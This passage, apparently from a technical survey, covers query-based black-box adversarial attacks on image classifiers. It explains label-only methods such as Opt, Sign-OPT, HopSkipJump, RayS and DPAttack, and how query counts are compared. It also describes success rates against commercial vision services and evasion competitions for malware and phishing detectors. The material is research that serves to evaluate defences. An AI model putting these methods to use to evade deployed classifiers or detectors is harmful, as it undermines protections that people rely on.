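The proxy score takes many queries to compute because each value averages the results of $n$ queries, and one NES estimate needs 50 values. It is also imprecise. If 40 of 50 copies keep the label, the estimated share is 0.8, but chance alone typically moves that estimate by about 0.06. A small step changes the true share by much less, so the attacker has to average over many copies or many steps to see the effect. In the tests on InceptionV3, the label-only attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries, about 54 times as many as the attack that also saw the top label's score. Both attacks saw only one label, so the whole difference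 comes from hiding that label's score.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Cheng, Le and colleagues found a quantity that an attacker can measure precisely with labels alone. Choose a direction $\theta$ and move away from the original image $x_0$ along it until the label changes. The distance covered is

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : f\left(x_0 + \lambda\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\right) \neq y_0\right\},$$

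where $f$ returns the predicted label and $y_0$ is the original one. For a targeted attack, the condition is that the label equals the target. The label jumps, but $g$ usually changes smoothly, because a slightly different direction usually meets the boundary at a slightly different distance. The attack, called Opt, looks for the direction in which $g$ is smallest.

The attacker measures $g$ by binary search. Suppose the original image is labeled "Indian elephant" and an image 100 units away in direction $\theta$ gets another label. The attacker queries the point halfway between them. If that point is still labeled "Indian elephant", the boundary lies in the outer half of the interval, and otherwise in the inner half. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, to about 0.1 units. The attacker also needs a few queries to find the starting interval,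 moving out or in from the last known distance in steps of 1%.

With $g$ in place of a score, Opt can use the methods of score-based attacks. It changes the direction $\theta$ slightly, measures the distance again, and estimates the slope from the difference. It averages this over 20 random changes and adjusts $\theta$ to shorten the distance. Each averaged estimate takes about 21 distance measurements, or roughly 200 queries, and choosing the step length takes more.

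Cheng and colleagues compared Opt with the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, without a target label. After about 125,000 queries, the average Euclidean length of the change was 4.7 for Opt and 6.0 for the Boundary Attack. It fell to 3.1 for Opt after about 240,000 queries and 3.8 for the Boundary Attack after about 260,000, while the white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner reached 1.9. Opt's advantage did not hold in targeted attacks on the small images of CIFAR-10, where it did about as well as the Boundary Attack up to 60,000 queries and then converged to slightly larger changes.

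Opt also works on models that have no gradients, such as gradient boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. With about 32,000 queries per image, it fooled such a model on handwritten digits with changes averaging 0.55 in length, roughly half of what it needed against a neural network on the same dataset. The lack of a gradient therefore did not protect the trees.

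### One query for each sign

Using ten queries to measure every distance is wasteful if the attacker only needs to know whether a new direction is better than the old one. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) makes that comparison with one query. It takes the distance $g(\theta)$ already measured for the current direction and queries the point at the same distance in the new direction. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is closer in the new direction. If the label is unchanged, the boundary is further away.

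Sign-OPT uses a single query to learn whether a change of direction increases or decreases the distance to the decision boundary, but not by how much. It tries 200 random changes, gives each a plus sign if the distance increases and a minus sign if it decreases, and averages the signed changes. The attack then steps in the direction opposite to this average and measures the new distance by binary search. It therefore measures the distance precisely only when it moves, not for each of the 200 changes.

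Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use signs in a similar way but apply the random changes to the image instead of the direction. At a point $x_t$ on the boundary, they estimate the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b,$$

where each $u_b$ is a random direction of length one, $\delta$ is a small step, and $\phi$ is $+1$ if the attack succeeds at that point and $-1$ if it doesn't. The Boundary Attack throws away every step that leads back to the original label. HopSkipJump uses those failures as well, because a direction that restores the original label points away from the attacker's goal, and its opposite is therefore useful.

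An example with two input values, $a$ and $b$, shows how the estimate works. Let the boundary be the line $2a + b = 4$, with the original image at $(0, 0)$ and the wrong label wherever $2a + b$ is greater than 4. The true gradient is $(2, 1)$, which the attacker doesn't know. The current image is $(1, 2)$, which lies on the line. The attacker sends four probes with $\delta = 0.1$:

| Direction | Image sent | Value of 2a + b | Sign | Signed direction |
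|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.1, 2) | 4.2 | + | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2.1) | 4.1 | + | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | (0.9, 2) | 3.8 | − | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.06, 2.08) | 4.2 | + | (0.6, 0.8) |

The attacker sees only the signs. The average of the signed directions is $(0.65, 0.45)$, and its cosine similarity with the true gradient is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.65 + 1 \times 0.45}{\sqrt{0.65^2 + 0.45^2}\,\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.99.$$

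The attack now takes a step of length 1 along this estimate, further into the region with the wrong label, and reaches about $(1.82, 2.57)$. A binary search along the line from there to the original finds the boundary again at about $(1.17, 1.65)$. The distance from the original has fallen from 2.24 to 2.03, and the shortest possible distance is 1.79. Each round of HopSkipJump estimates the gradient, steps along it, and searches back to the boundary.

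Four probes can give a useful estimate of the gradient in two dimensions, but not in 150,528. In that many dimensions, a random direction of length one typically has a component of only about 1/388 along the gradient. If the image is further from the boundary than about $\delta/388$, where $\delta$ is the length of the step, nearly all the probes return the same label and reveal little. HopSkipJump must therefore return to the boundary after every move. A longer step would tolerate a greater distance from the boundary, but the boundary's curvature would then distort the estimate. Under the analysis by Chen and colleagues, $\delta$ should be inversely proportional to the number of input values.

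On the boundary itself, signs are almost as useful as slopes. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, prove that the signs for $q$ random directions at right angles to one another capture on average a share of

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)\right)$$

of the gradient's squared length, where $d$ is the number of input values. Exact slopes in the same directions would capture $q/d$. For 200 directions and an InceptionV3 image, the shares are 0.048% and 0.075%, so knowing only the signs costs about a third. The much larger difference in query counts between label-only and score-based attacks must then come mostly from other tasks, such as reaching the boundary, returning to it after each step, and shrinking the large change with which the attack begins.

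Sign-OPT's own tests show how many queries the single-query sign saves. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the change to the image in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images, and the share of images whose change was shorter than 3. Guessing Smart is a variant of the Boundary Attack that biases its random steps, for instance toward coarse patterns.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
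|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 / 0% | 17.40 / 16.6% | 4.62 / 41.6% |
| Opt | 83.85 / 2.0% | 16.77 / 14.0% | 4.27 / 34.0% |
| Guessing Smart | 16.69 / 12.0% | 13.27 / 12.0% | 12.88 / 12.0% |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 / 8.0% | 2.99 / 50.0% | 1.21 / 90.0% |

With 30,000 queries, Sign-OPT made smaller changes than Opt with 160,000. At 160,000 queries, it also did better than Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, whose changes averaged 1.51 and which succeeded on 80% of the images. Guessing Smart was the best of the four at 4,000 queries and the worst at 160,000, so the ranking depends on the budget. On smaller images, Cheng and colleagues found that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump needed similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at the start, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with smaller changes.

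### Searching without a gradient

When the perturbation limit applies to each input value separately, an attacker can work without gradients, as the Square Attack does with scores. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) applies the same idea to labels. It considers only directions in which every input value moves up or down by the same amount, and searches for the combination of ups and downs that reaches the boundary at the shortest distance.

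RayS starts with a plus sign for every value and measures the distance to the boundary by binary search. It then splits the list of values into two halves and flips all the signs in one half. To check whether the flip helps, it queries the model once at the current best distance. If the model still gets the image wrong, RayS keeps the flip and measures the new, shorter distance. If not, it undoes the flip. After trying both halves, it moves on to quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

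Large blocks work early on because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, the same regularity that Bandits and the Square Attack use. However, Xu and colleagues note that the method handles only untargeted attacks with a limit on how much each value can change, so it has a narrower use than the others.

Chen also used RayS to check defences that appeared robust. Several of them were less accurate under RayS than under projected gradient descent, the standard white-box attack, by as much as 28%. RayS never uses the gradient, so it can do more damage than an attack with more access when a defence makes the gradient misleading.

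### Total queries on a common benchmark

Papers that introduce an attack choose the budgets, images and competing attacks for their own tests. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) ran five of these attacks on the same task, an untargeted attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50. They reported the median number of queries each attack needed to bring the median change to the image down to a set size. This number includes all queries, at least half of which returned the label that the attacker wanted to avoid.

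| Measure of the change | Attack | Median total queries |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of 10 | Opt | 9,731 |
| Euclidean length of 10 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 |
| Euclidean length of 10 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 |
| Euclidean length of 10 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 |
| At most 8/255 for any value | HopSkipJump | 3,591 |
| At most 8/255 for any value | RayS | 328 |

Query counts in the upper and lower parts of the table can't be compared with each other, because the attack's task differs between the two measures. HopSkipJump appears in both parts and needed about twice as many queries in the lower one. Under the Euclidean measure, HopSkipJump used about 40% as many queries as the Boundary Attack. Under the limit on each value, RayS used less than a tenth as many as HopSkipJump.

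The Boundary Attack's 4,555 queries are a tiny fraction of the 1.2 million it took to converge, because it reaches a perturbation length of 10 early in its run. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the whole image, changes each value by less than 7 of the 255 brightness steps. The target length also affects the ranking. Opt needed more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack here, but outperformed it in Opt's own tests, where the attacks continued down to lengths of 3 to 7.

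Debenedetti and colleagues also break each attack into two basic operations. A check is one query that tests whether a point has the wrong label. A distance measurement is a binary search along one direction that takes about ten queries at the precision described above. In the next table, $n$ is the number of random directions tried in a round, and $m$ is the average number of step lengths tried.

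| Attack | Checks per round | Distance measurements per round |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | n + 1 | 0 |
| Opt | 0 | n + m + 1 |
| Sign-OPT | n | m + 1 |
| HopSkipJump | n | 2 |
| RayS | 1 | 1 |

Opt measures the distance to the decision boundary in every direction it tries, and each measurement takes many queries. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump replace most of these measurements with single queries that check the predicted label. The Boundary Attack uses only these single-query checks, but it makes less progress per round because it moves at random. RayS uses by far the fewest queries per round because it tries one change at a time and acts on each result immediately.

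### Budgets below 1,000 queries

For several years, papers on query-limited attacks typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries per image. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) studied what an attacker could do with only labels and fewer than 1,000 queries. Their attack tries changes already within the perturbation limit and stops at the first one that fools the model, rather than starting with a large change and shrinking it.

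The attack chooses each query by Bayesian optimization, a method designed to need few tests. A statistical model predicts the result of every possible change to the image and how uncertain that prediction is, and the attack tries the most promising change. Bayesian optimization is impractical with hundreds of thousands of input values, so the attack searches over a much smaller pattern and expands it to the full image. In one example, a pattern of 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 numbers was enough to make a ResNet-50 label a studio couch as a shoe store.

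Every query before the first success returns the same result, so the statistical model can use these queries only to identify areas to avoid. In effect, the attack spreads its attempts over a small space in which successful changes are fairly common. Shukla and colleagues report success rates 2 to 10 times as high as those of earlier attacks, with 10 to 20 times fewer queries. These results are mainly evidence for searching over coarse patterns, since labels give the optimizer so little information.

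### Results from December 2025 and January 2026

In December 2025, Xu and colleagues added momentum to the distance search. Their attack, ARS-OPT, tracks the direction of its recent progress and estimates the slope at a point slightly ahead in that direction, using signs as Sign-OPT does. One version, ARS-OPT-S, draws its random directions from patterns of 56 × 56 × 3 numbers. Another, PARS-OPT, adds the gradients of surrogate models to the random directions.

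The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and two targets, the convolutional network Inception-v4 and the Swin Transformer. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the change to the image. In each cell, the first number is for untargeted attacks after 2,000 queries, the second for untargeted attacks after 10,000, and the third for targeted attacks after 20,000. PARS-OPT used two surrogates.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer |
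|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 / 11.65 / 19.52 | 45.86 / 10.64 / 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 / 8.79 / 16.28 | 53.40 / 9.90 / 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 / 9.30 / 12.69 | 41.91 / 7.21 / 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 / 3.92 / 7.38 | 23.04 / 3.99 / 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT | 9.91 / 3.05 / 12.32 | 12.73 / 3.23 / 6.90 |

Momentum alone made little difference in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, and ARS-OPT, which relies on it, finished slightly behind Sign-OPT. Momentum helped more against the transformer and in targeted attacks. Surrogates helped most at 2,000 queries, when the attacker knows least about the target. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, the coarse patterns of ARS-OPT-S worked better than surrogates.

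Surrogates also made a large difference against CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An untargeted attack counted as successful if the length of the change stayed below a threshold, about 12 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. With 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of the images, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, and PARS-OPT with two surrogates on 78.8%.

Targeted attacks still need many queries when the attacker sees only labels. After 2,000 queries against Inception-v4, the best method Xu and colleagues tested still changed the image by an average of 42.6. Spread evenly over the image, that would shift every value by about 21 of the 255 brightness steps, which is easy to see.

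Untargeted attacks that limit the change to each input value now need far fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced DPAttack, which builds on RayS and improves both its starting point and its search.

RayS uses the same starting direction for every image, with a plus sign for every value. DPAttack instead bases its first direction on the image. It divides the image into small blocks and measures how strongly each spatial frequency, from coarse shading to fine texture, varies from block to block. It then draws random noise with the same mix of frequencies and uses the signs of that noise as its first direction, which takes no queries. On a ResNet-50, the average distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 in this direction and 0.518 in RayS's starting direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. For many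 images, the starting distance is therefore already close to the usual limit of 0.05.

The search then flips groups of neighbouring values that share a sign, whereas RayS divides the image into equal blocks regardless of the pattern. This leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 groups to decide on, depending on the block size, instead of 150,528 separate values.

Liu and colleagues tested the attacks on 200 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 0.05. The averages and medians count only successful attacks. ADBA, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, uses fewer queries than RayS because it compares two candidate directions without precisely measuring the distance to the decision boundary along either one.

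| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Success within 1,000 queries | Average queries (limit 1,000) | Median queries (limit 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 20.5% | 164 | 150 |
| RayS | 16.5% | 89.5% | 312 | 226 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 93.5% | 163 | 97 |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 97.5% | 131 | 36 |

HopSkipJump's low average is misleading because it comes from only the easiest fifth of the images to attack. The DPAttack figures are for the version that picks a block size for each image, which takes about 15 queries. With the block size fixed beforehand, DPAttack fooled the model on 20.5% of the images within five queries.

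These results bring label-only attacks close to score-based ones on this task. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 5,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on every image, averaging 180 queries with a median of 39. The Square Attack, which sees the scores, averaged 73 queries with a median of 11 against the same architecture at the same perturbation limit, and its failure rate rounded to zero. The two tests used different images, but they suggest that an attack that sees only the label needs about 2.5 to 3.5 times as many queries on this task. *Random Logit Scaling* estimates that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, which is out of date for untargeted attacks of this kind.

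DPAttack was less effective against other models. Against a larger CLIP model, tested on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, it succeeded on 78.5% of the images within 1,000 queries and needed a limit of 40,000 to succeed on all of them. Against an ImageNet network trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on only 48.5% within 1,000 queries, four percentage points more than RayS.

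Four commercial image-labelling services were easier to attack than either of these models. With the same limit of 0.05, DPAttack changed the label on all the test images at Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90% at Baidu and 75% at Tencent. Successful attacks took about 20 queries on average.

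## Counting queries as the cost of an attack

Researchers compare black-box attacks mainly by how many queries they make, because the count does not depend on the attacker's hardware. The Square Attack, for example, needs as many queries on a laptop as on a server. Ilyas and colleagues also use the count to represent time or money, and Suya and colleagues add the risk of detection. The conversion is simplest when each query adds about the same amount of time, money or risk.

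### The usual measures

Most tests set a cap, the number of queries after which the researchers stop and record a failure. Suppose a test uses $N$ images, and let $q_i$ be the number of queries the attack makes on image $i$, which equals the cap if the attack fails. If $W$ is the set of images on which it succeeds, and $|W|$ is their number, then

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{|W|}{N}, \qquad \text{mean over successes} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} q_i.$$

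Zheng and colleagues compared 29 query attacks by success rate and by the mean and median number of queries. The mean is more sensitive than the median to a few very hard images. Some papers also give the success rate within several smaller budgets, which shows how quickly an attack works.

For label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump, which start from an image the model already misclassifies, researchers often fix the number of queries and report how much the final image still differs from the original.

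### Five images and two attacks

Suppose two attacks are run on the same five images with a cap of 1,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on three images with 100 queries each and fails on the other two. Attack B succeeds on all five with 400 queries each.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate within 100 queries | 60% | 0% |
| Success rate within 1,000 queries | 60% | 100% |
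| Mean over successes | 100 | 400 |
| Median over all five images | 100 | 400 |
| Mean with failures counted at the cap | 460 | 400 |
| All queries divided by successes | 767 | 400 |

A appears to need a quarter as many queries as B when only successes are counted. If failures are included at the cap, A averages (3 × 100 + 2 × 1,000) / 5 = 460 queries, which is more than B. The difference is even larger for someone who wants many adversarial examples, since A used 2,300 queries to produce only three.

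The reversal also depends on the cap. With a cap of 850 queries, the two attacks would have the same average. With a cap of 500, A would again have the lower average, at 260, and with a cap of 10,000, A would average 4,060. An average that includes failures is hard to interpret without knowing the cap.

The same thing happens with real attacks. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, NES averaged slightly fewer queries over its successes than the version of Bandits that uses only the similarity between steps, but it failed almost twice as often. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the cap in those tests, the averages are about 3,570 for NES and 2,730 for Bandits. The paper handles the problem differently, by also averaging over only the images on which NES succeeded. On those images, this version of Bandits needed 1,214 queries and NES needed 1,735.

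The reversal is larger in Liu and colleagues' tests of label-only attacks. HopSkipJump averages 164 queries and RayS 312 when failures are excluded, but counting each failure as 1,000 queries, the limit in these tests, raises the averages to about 829 for HopSkipJump and about 384 for RayS.

### Attackers who can choose their images

All these averages assume that the attacker does not select which images to attack. Someone with a large supply of images like the five above could use attack A, give up on each image after 100 queries, and use 500 / 3 ≈ 167 queries per success, less than half as many as B needs.

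Suya, Evans and Tian tested this idea in a poster titled *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*. Their attacker wants a batch of adversarial examples with as few queries as possible. In medical insurance fraud, for example, each altered image may be worth money and each query risks exposure. They used 500 small photographs of cats from CIFAR-10 and tried to make a classifier label each one "ship". On average, ZOO needed 32,590 queries per image, and AutoZOOM, a version of ZOO designed to use fewer queries, needed 4,263.

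Both averages were above the median. AutoZOOM failed on about 180 of the 500 images, reaching its cap of 10,000 queries on each, and these failures account for about 84% of its average. On the images it solved, it averaged about 1,000 queries.

The images that were easy to attack were also easy to find. Suya, Evans and Tian ranked the cat images by the score the model gave to "ship" before the attack, and attacked the highest-scoring ones first. To obtain 50 adversarial examples, AutoZOOM then needed 3.7% of the queries it needed with the images in random order. An attacker who knew all the query counts beforehand would have needed about two thirds as many queries as one using this ranking.

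An attacker can save queries this way only when free to choose which images to alter. The savings shrink as the attacker needs more of the 500 images, and they disappear if the attacker has to alter one particular photograph. The ranking also uses the score for "ship", which a label-only attacker doesn't see.

In an untargeted attack, even the ranking may be unnecessary. Suya and colleagues report in their survey that the Square Attack's random starting pattern fooled InceptionV3 on about 35% of images with a single query. An attacker with enough images could skip the search, send one such query per image, and need about three queries per success.

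The average query count is still useful for comparing algorithms. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one image per class, and concluded that such a set is varied enough to give reliable results. But the average is a poor estimate of how many queries an attacker would need if they could choose which images to attack.

### Work on the attacker's own computer

Some attacks save queries by computing more locally. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on InceptionV3: RayS and the Bayesian optimization attack by Shukla and colleagues. At small query counts, the Bayesian attack succeeded on more images. When they plotted the same runs against local running time, RayS did much better. The Bayesian attack becomes very slow because its statistical model keeps a table relating every past query to every other, and this table has a million entries after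 1,000 queries.

An attacker who can query the target freely would prefer RayS, while one who fears detection might accept the slower attack. When Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison with all the scores visible, the Square Attack beat the Bayesian attack on both measures, so there was no such trade-off.

Query counts don't help compare pure transfer attacks, so papers usually give each attack the same number of optimization steps, typically 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of five images. In targeted attacks on a DenseNet, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after equal numbers of steps, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better after equal time. With enough steps, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

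The local work can be considerable. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes a transfer attack on multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. With three surrogates, the attack succeeded 81.4% of the time and took about 245 seconds of computing per image. A faster setting succeeded 71.7% of the time.

An attacker who uses surrogate models also has to train or obtain them, and a query count doesn't include that work. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* reports a way to train surrogates for ImageNet with 2.4 exaflops of computation (2.4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), compared with 11.6 exaflops for an ensemble of separately trained networks. Attackers of ImageNet classifiers can usually download trained models, but Suya and colleagues warn that this may not be possible in other fields, especially where security matters.

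An attacker without a suitable surrogate can try to copy the target. Suya and colleagues cite one extraction method, DisGUIDE, that uses at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model. The Square Attack averaged 147 queries per image in the CIFAR-10 tests by Krone and colleagues. At that rate, copying the target would save queries only after about 27,000 images, even if every adversarial example made on the copy also fooled the target.

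Unlike the query count, running time varies with the hardware and the quality of the code. For query attacks, Suya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting running time alongside the query count.

### Comparisons with unequal access

A new attack can appear efficient because it is compared with attacks that use fewer resources. ODS-RGF, for example, uses surrogate models to choose the directions it tests on the target. In the paper that introduced it, ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates.

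Suya and colleagues combined the Square Attack with the same four surrogates to make Hybrid-Square. It first makes an adversarial example on the surrogates and tries it on the target, then runs the ordinary Square Attack only on the images for which that fails. The table gives the results under the original paper's setup, which differs from that of the Square Attack tests described earlier.

| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
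|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

When both methods had the same access, ODS-RGF needed more than ten times as many queries as the older method. Its apparent advantage came from having surrogates, which it used less effectively than a plain transfer attempt would have.

Missing comparisons cause similar problems. The paper on the label-only Bayesian attack did not compare it with RayS, which had appeared at the same conference a year earlier. In this case the omission did not change the result, because the Bayesian attack turned out to be better at low query counts.

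### Ensemble attacks that gain little from feedback

Attacks that use an ensemble of surrogates, such as BASES, have the lowest reported query counts. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using the target's responses to refine the image helps.

The benchmark covers eight methods, including BASES and GFCS, whose original papers used between 3 and 20 surrogates. It has 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In some, the surrogates are similar in design to the target. In others, they come from different families of networks, or the target is a robust model, built to resist adversarial examples. All attacks have the same query budget.

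The most informative comparison is with a baseline called the naive average, which gives every surrogate equal weight throughout and queries the target only to check whether the current image works. According to Brau and colleagues, refinement never improved on this baseline. The choice of surrogates mattered most. Success was high when they resembled the target and fell sharply when the ensemble mixed different model families. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found a related pattern, in which ensemble attacks were consistently strong against convolutional networks but less predictable against transformers.

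These results suggest that BASES's success rate against VGG-19 may have risen from 54% to 96% at least partly because the attack had up to 50 attempts. The target's feedback may also have guided the search, but extra attempts can raise the success rate without any guidance. The query count of such an attack may therefore be little more than a count of attempts.

Checking results against the target is still valuable. In the transfer experiments by Suya and colleagues, the images fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success against the target kept rising for much longer. Against one robust target, success peaked after about ten steps even though the surrogates' loss, which the attack was optimizing, continued to improve. An attacker who can't query the target therefore can't reliably tell when to stop.

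This kind of check needs only the label, so an attack that works as well as the naive average gains little from confidence scores. The finding does not extend to attacks without surrogates, such as NES and the Square Attack, which rely entirely on feedback from the target. It is consistent with the result from Zheng and colleagues that surrogate-assisted attacks are the most efficient score-based attacks. That ranking is evidence that surrogates save queries, but it does not separate the effect of the surrogates from that of the feedback.

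### A competition that counted queries

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition used query counts to help rank people rather than algorithms. Entrants had to get malicious files past detection models while keeping the files functional. Microsoft announced in *machine learning security evasion competition 2020 invites researchers to defend and attack* (2020) that entrants would see only labels and that their total number of queries would affect the ranking.

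CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) explains that the contest ranked entrants by number of evasions and broke ties in favor of the entrant with fewer queries. The organizers noticed that people submitted files much more slowly and seemed cautious. Ryan Reeves took the lead in the final hours by matching the top score with fewer queries, but lost it when the organizers discovered that a bug had let through files that no longer worked.

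In the 2021 phishing track, entrants had to get 10 web pages past 7 models, for a maximum of 70 points. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) lists four teams with full marks, which had used 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 calls, so the tie-break on number of calls decided the winner. Another entrant made 110,222 calls and scored 3 points. The winners, a team from Kaspersky, had seen the figure of 343 on the leaderboard and ruled out standard attacks because they would take too many calls.

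A complete solution required 70 calls, so the winners used only 250 more than the minimum. The organizers had expected that a successful trick would often work on every page, which makes an average per input less meaningful than for image attacks. The contest also counted every call an entrant made, including those spent on ideas that failed, so its count was broader than the usual figure in a paper.

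It is unclear what counted as one query in the 2021 MLSEC malware track. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the track's winner made 600 queries over six models and achieved 196 evasions, and describes this as one query for every two evasions. Those figures agree only if sending one file to all six models counts as a single query. If each model counts separately, the winner needed about three queries per evasion.

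In 2022 the organizers removed the limits on calls and left the count out of the results. A new face-recognition track, in which entrants had to make 90 altered images, received 891,640 requests, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022). Its winner made the most requests of any entrant, which was not true in the phishing track. The traffic made the system unstable, and the organizers had to restart it repeatedly.

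## What withholding or distorting scores achieves

A service can make attacks harder by returning only a label or altered scores, so that the attacker learns less from each query. The protection this gives depends on how many more queries the attacker then needs, and one early experiment suggested a very large number.

The targeted attacks on InceptionV3 by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries when the model returned all the scores, 49,624 (about 4 times as many) when it returned only the top score, and 2.7 million (about 234 times as many) when it returned only the label. The success rate changed much less, falling from 99.2% with all the scores to 93.6% with only the top score and 90% with only the label.

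The label-only test used 100 images instead of 1,000. With so few images, chance typically moves a success rate of 90% by about three percentage points, so the drop from 93.6% to 90% may be due to chance. The smaller sample can't explain the jump in the median number of queries. Hiding the last score made this attack need far more queries but did not stop it.

### A gap that depends on the attack

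The figure of 2.7 million comes from one algorithm, which uses the labels of noisy copies to estimate a score. If about fifty labels replace each score and nothing else changes, the attack needs about fifty times as many queries as it would with access to the top score, which is close to the observed ratio. The experiment therefore measured how many more queries this attack needs when it has to estimate scores from labels.

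Later label-only attacks measure the distance to the decision boundary instead. In tests by Xu and colleagues on Inception-v4, a targeted attack with 20,000 queries, less than 1% of 2.7 million, reduced the average Euclidean length of the change to 7.4. The limit that Ilyas and colleagues used, 0.05 for each value, allows a length of up to $0.05 \times \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 26$. The two limits are not equivalent, since a change of length 7.4 can still move a few values by more than 0.05, but 2.7 million is no longer a good estimate of how many queries a targeted label-only attack needs. In untargeted attacks with the same limit on each value, the best label-only attack now needs about 2.5 to 3.5 times as many queries as the Square Attack.

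A score does not always help the attacker. When Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks with the top score visible, SignFlip, which ignores the score, mostly did better than the attacks that used it. They also tried to improve label-only attacks by adding the score, and report that this was not straightforward.

Suya and colleagues found that targeted attacks with access to all the scores almost always succeeded, while the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries. Most of the information useful to a targeted attack is therefore in the scores below the top one. A service that already hides those scores gains little against current targeted attacks by also hiding the top score. Hiding the top score helps more against untargeted attacks, because the attacker can otherwise watch it fall as the image approaches the decision boundary.

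### Scores that stop responding

Some models return scores that barely respond to small changes in the input. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, has this effect. It relies on a number $T$, called the temperature, in the formula that turns a network's raw outputs $z_i$, the logits, into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities, and then sets the second network's temperature to 1 for normal use.

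Suppose the temperature is 100 during training, and the second network gives the elephant photograph scores of 0.827 for "Indian elephant" and 0.112 for "tusker". The ratio of these scores is about 7.4, or $e^2$, so the two logits differ by 200. At a temperature of 1, the ratio becomes $e^{200}$, roughly 1 followed by 87 zeros. In ordinary computer arithmetic, the network returns 1 for "Indian elephant" and 0 for everything else. If an attacker's change reduces the difference between the logits from 200 to 199, the output stays the same, so the attacker can't tell that the change helped.

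Dividing all the logits by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so the decision boundary does not move. Brendel and colleagues report that the defence first appeared to cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. When other researchers applied the same attacks to the logits instead of the probabilities, the rate returned to almost 100%.

Brendel and colleagues then gave their Boundary Attack only the labels of two distilled networks. It worked on both, while a simple gradient attack failed. On handwritten digits, distillation raised the median squared change per value only from 0.0036 to 0.0042. On CIFAR-10, the figure more than doubled, from 0.0000056 to 0.000013, which means the change itself was about 50% larger. The typical change to each CIFAR-10 value was still less than one of the 255 brightness steps, and smaller than the gradient attack had needed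 on the undefended network.

An output of 1 and 0 gives an attacker no more information than a label does. Defensive distillation therefore amounted to withholding scores in practice, and it did little to weaken an attack that never used them.

### Rounding and noise

Rounding works in a similar way but removes less information. If a service rounds to two decimals, the elephant's score of 0.827 becomes 0.83, and a change that lowers the true score to 0.826 doesn't show. ZOO, which moves one input value by 0.0001 at a time, would get the same rounded scores from nearly all its pairs of queries. The Square Attack makes larger changes, so rounding would affect it less.

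When a service rounds its scores, an attacker can also search for the point at which the reported score changes, for example from 0.83 to 0.82. That point lies on a boundary much like the one between two labels, so label-only attack methods apply to it. Rounded scores give the attacker many such boundaries to measure, some close to the original image, whereas a service that returns only a label gives just the boundary between labels.

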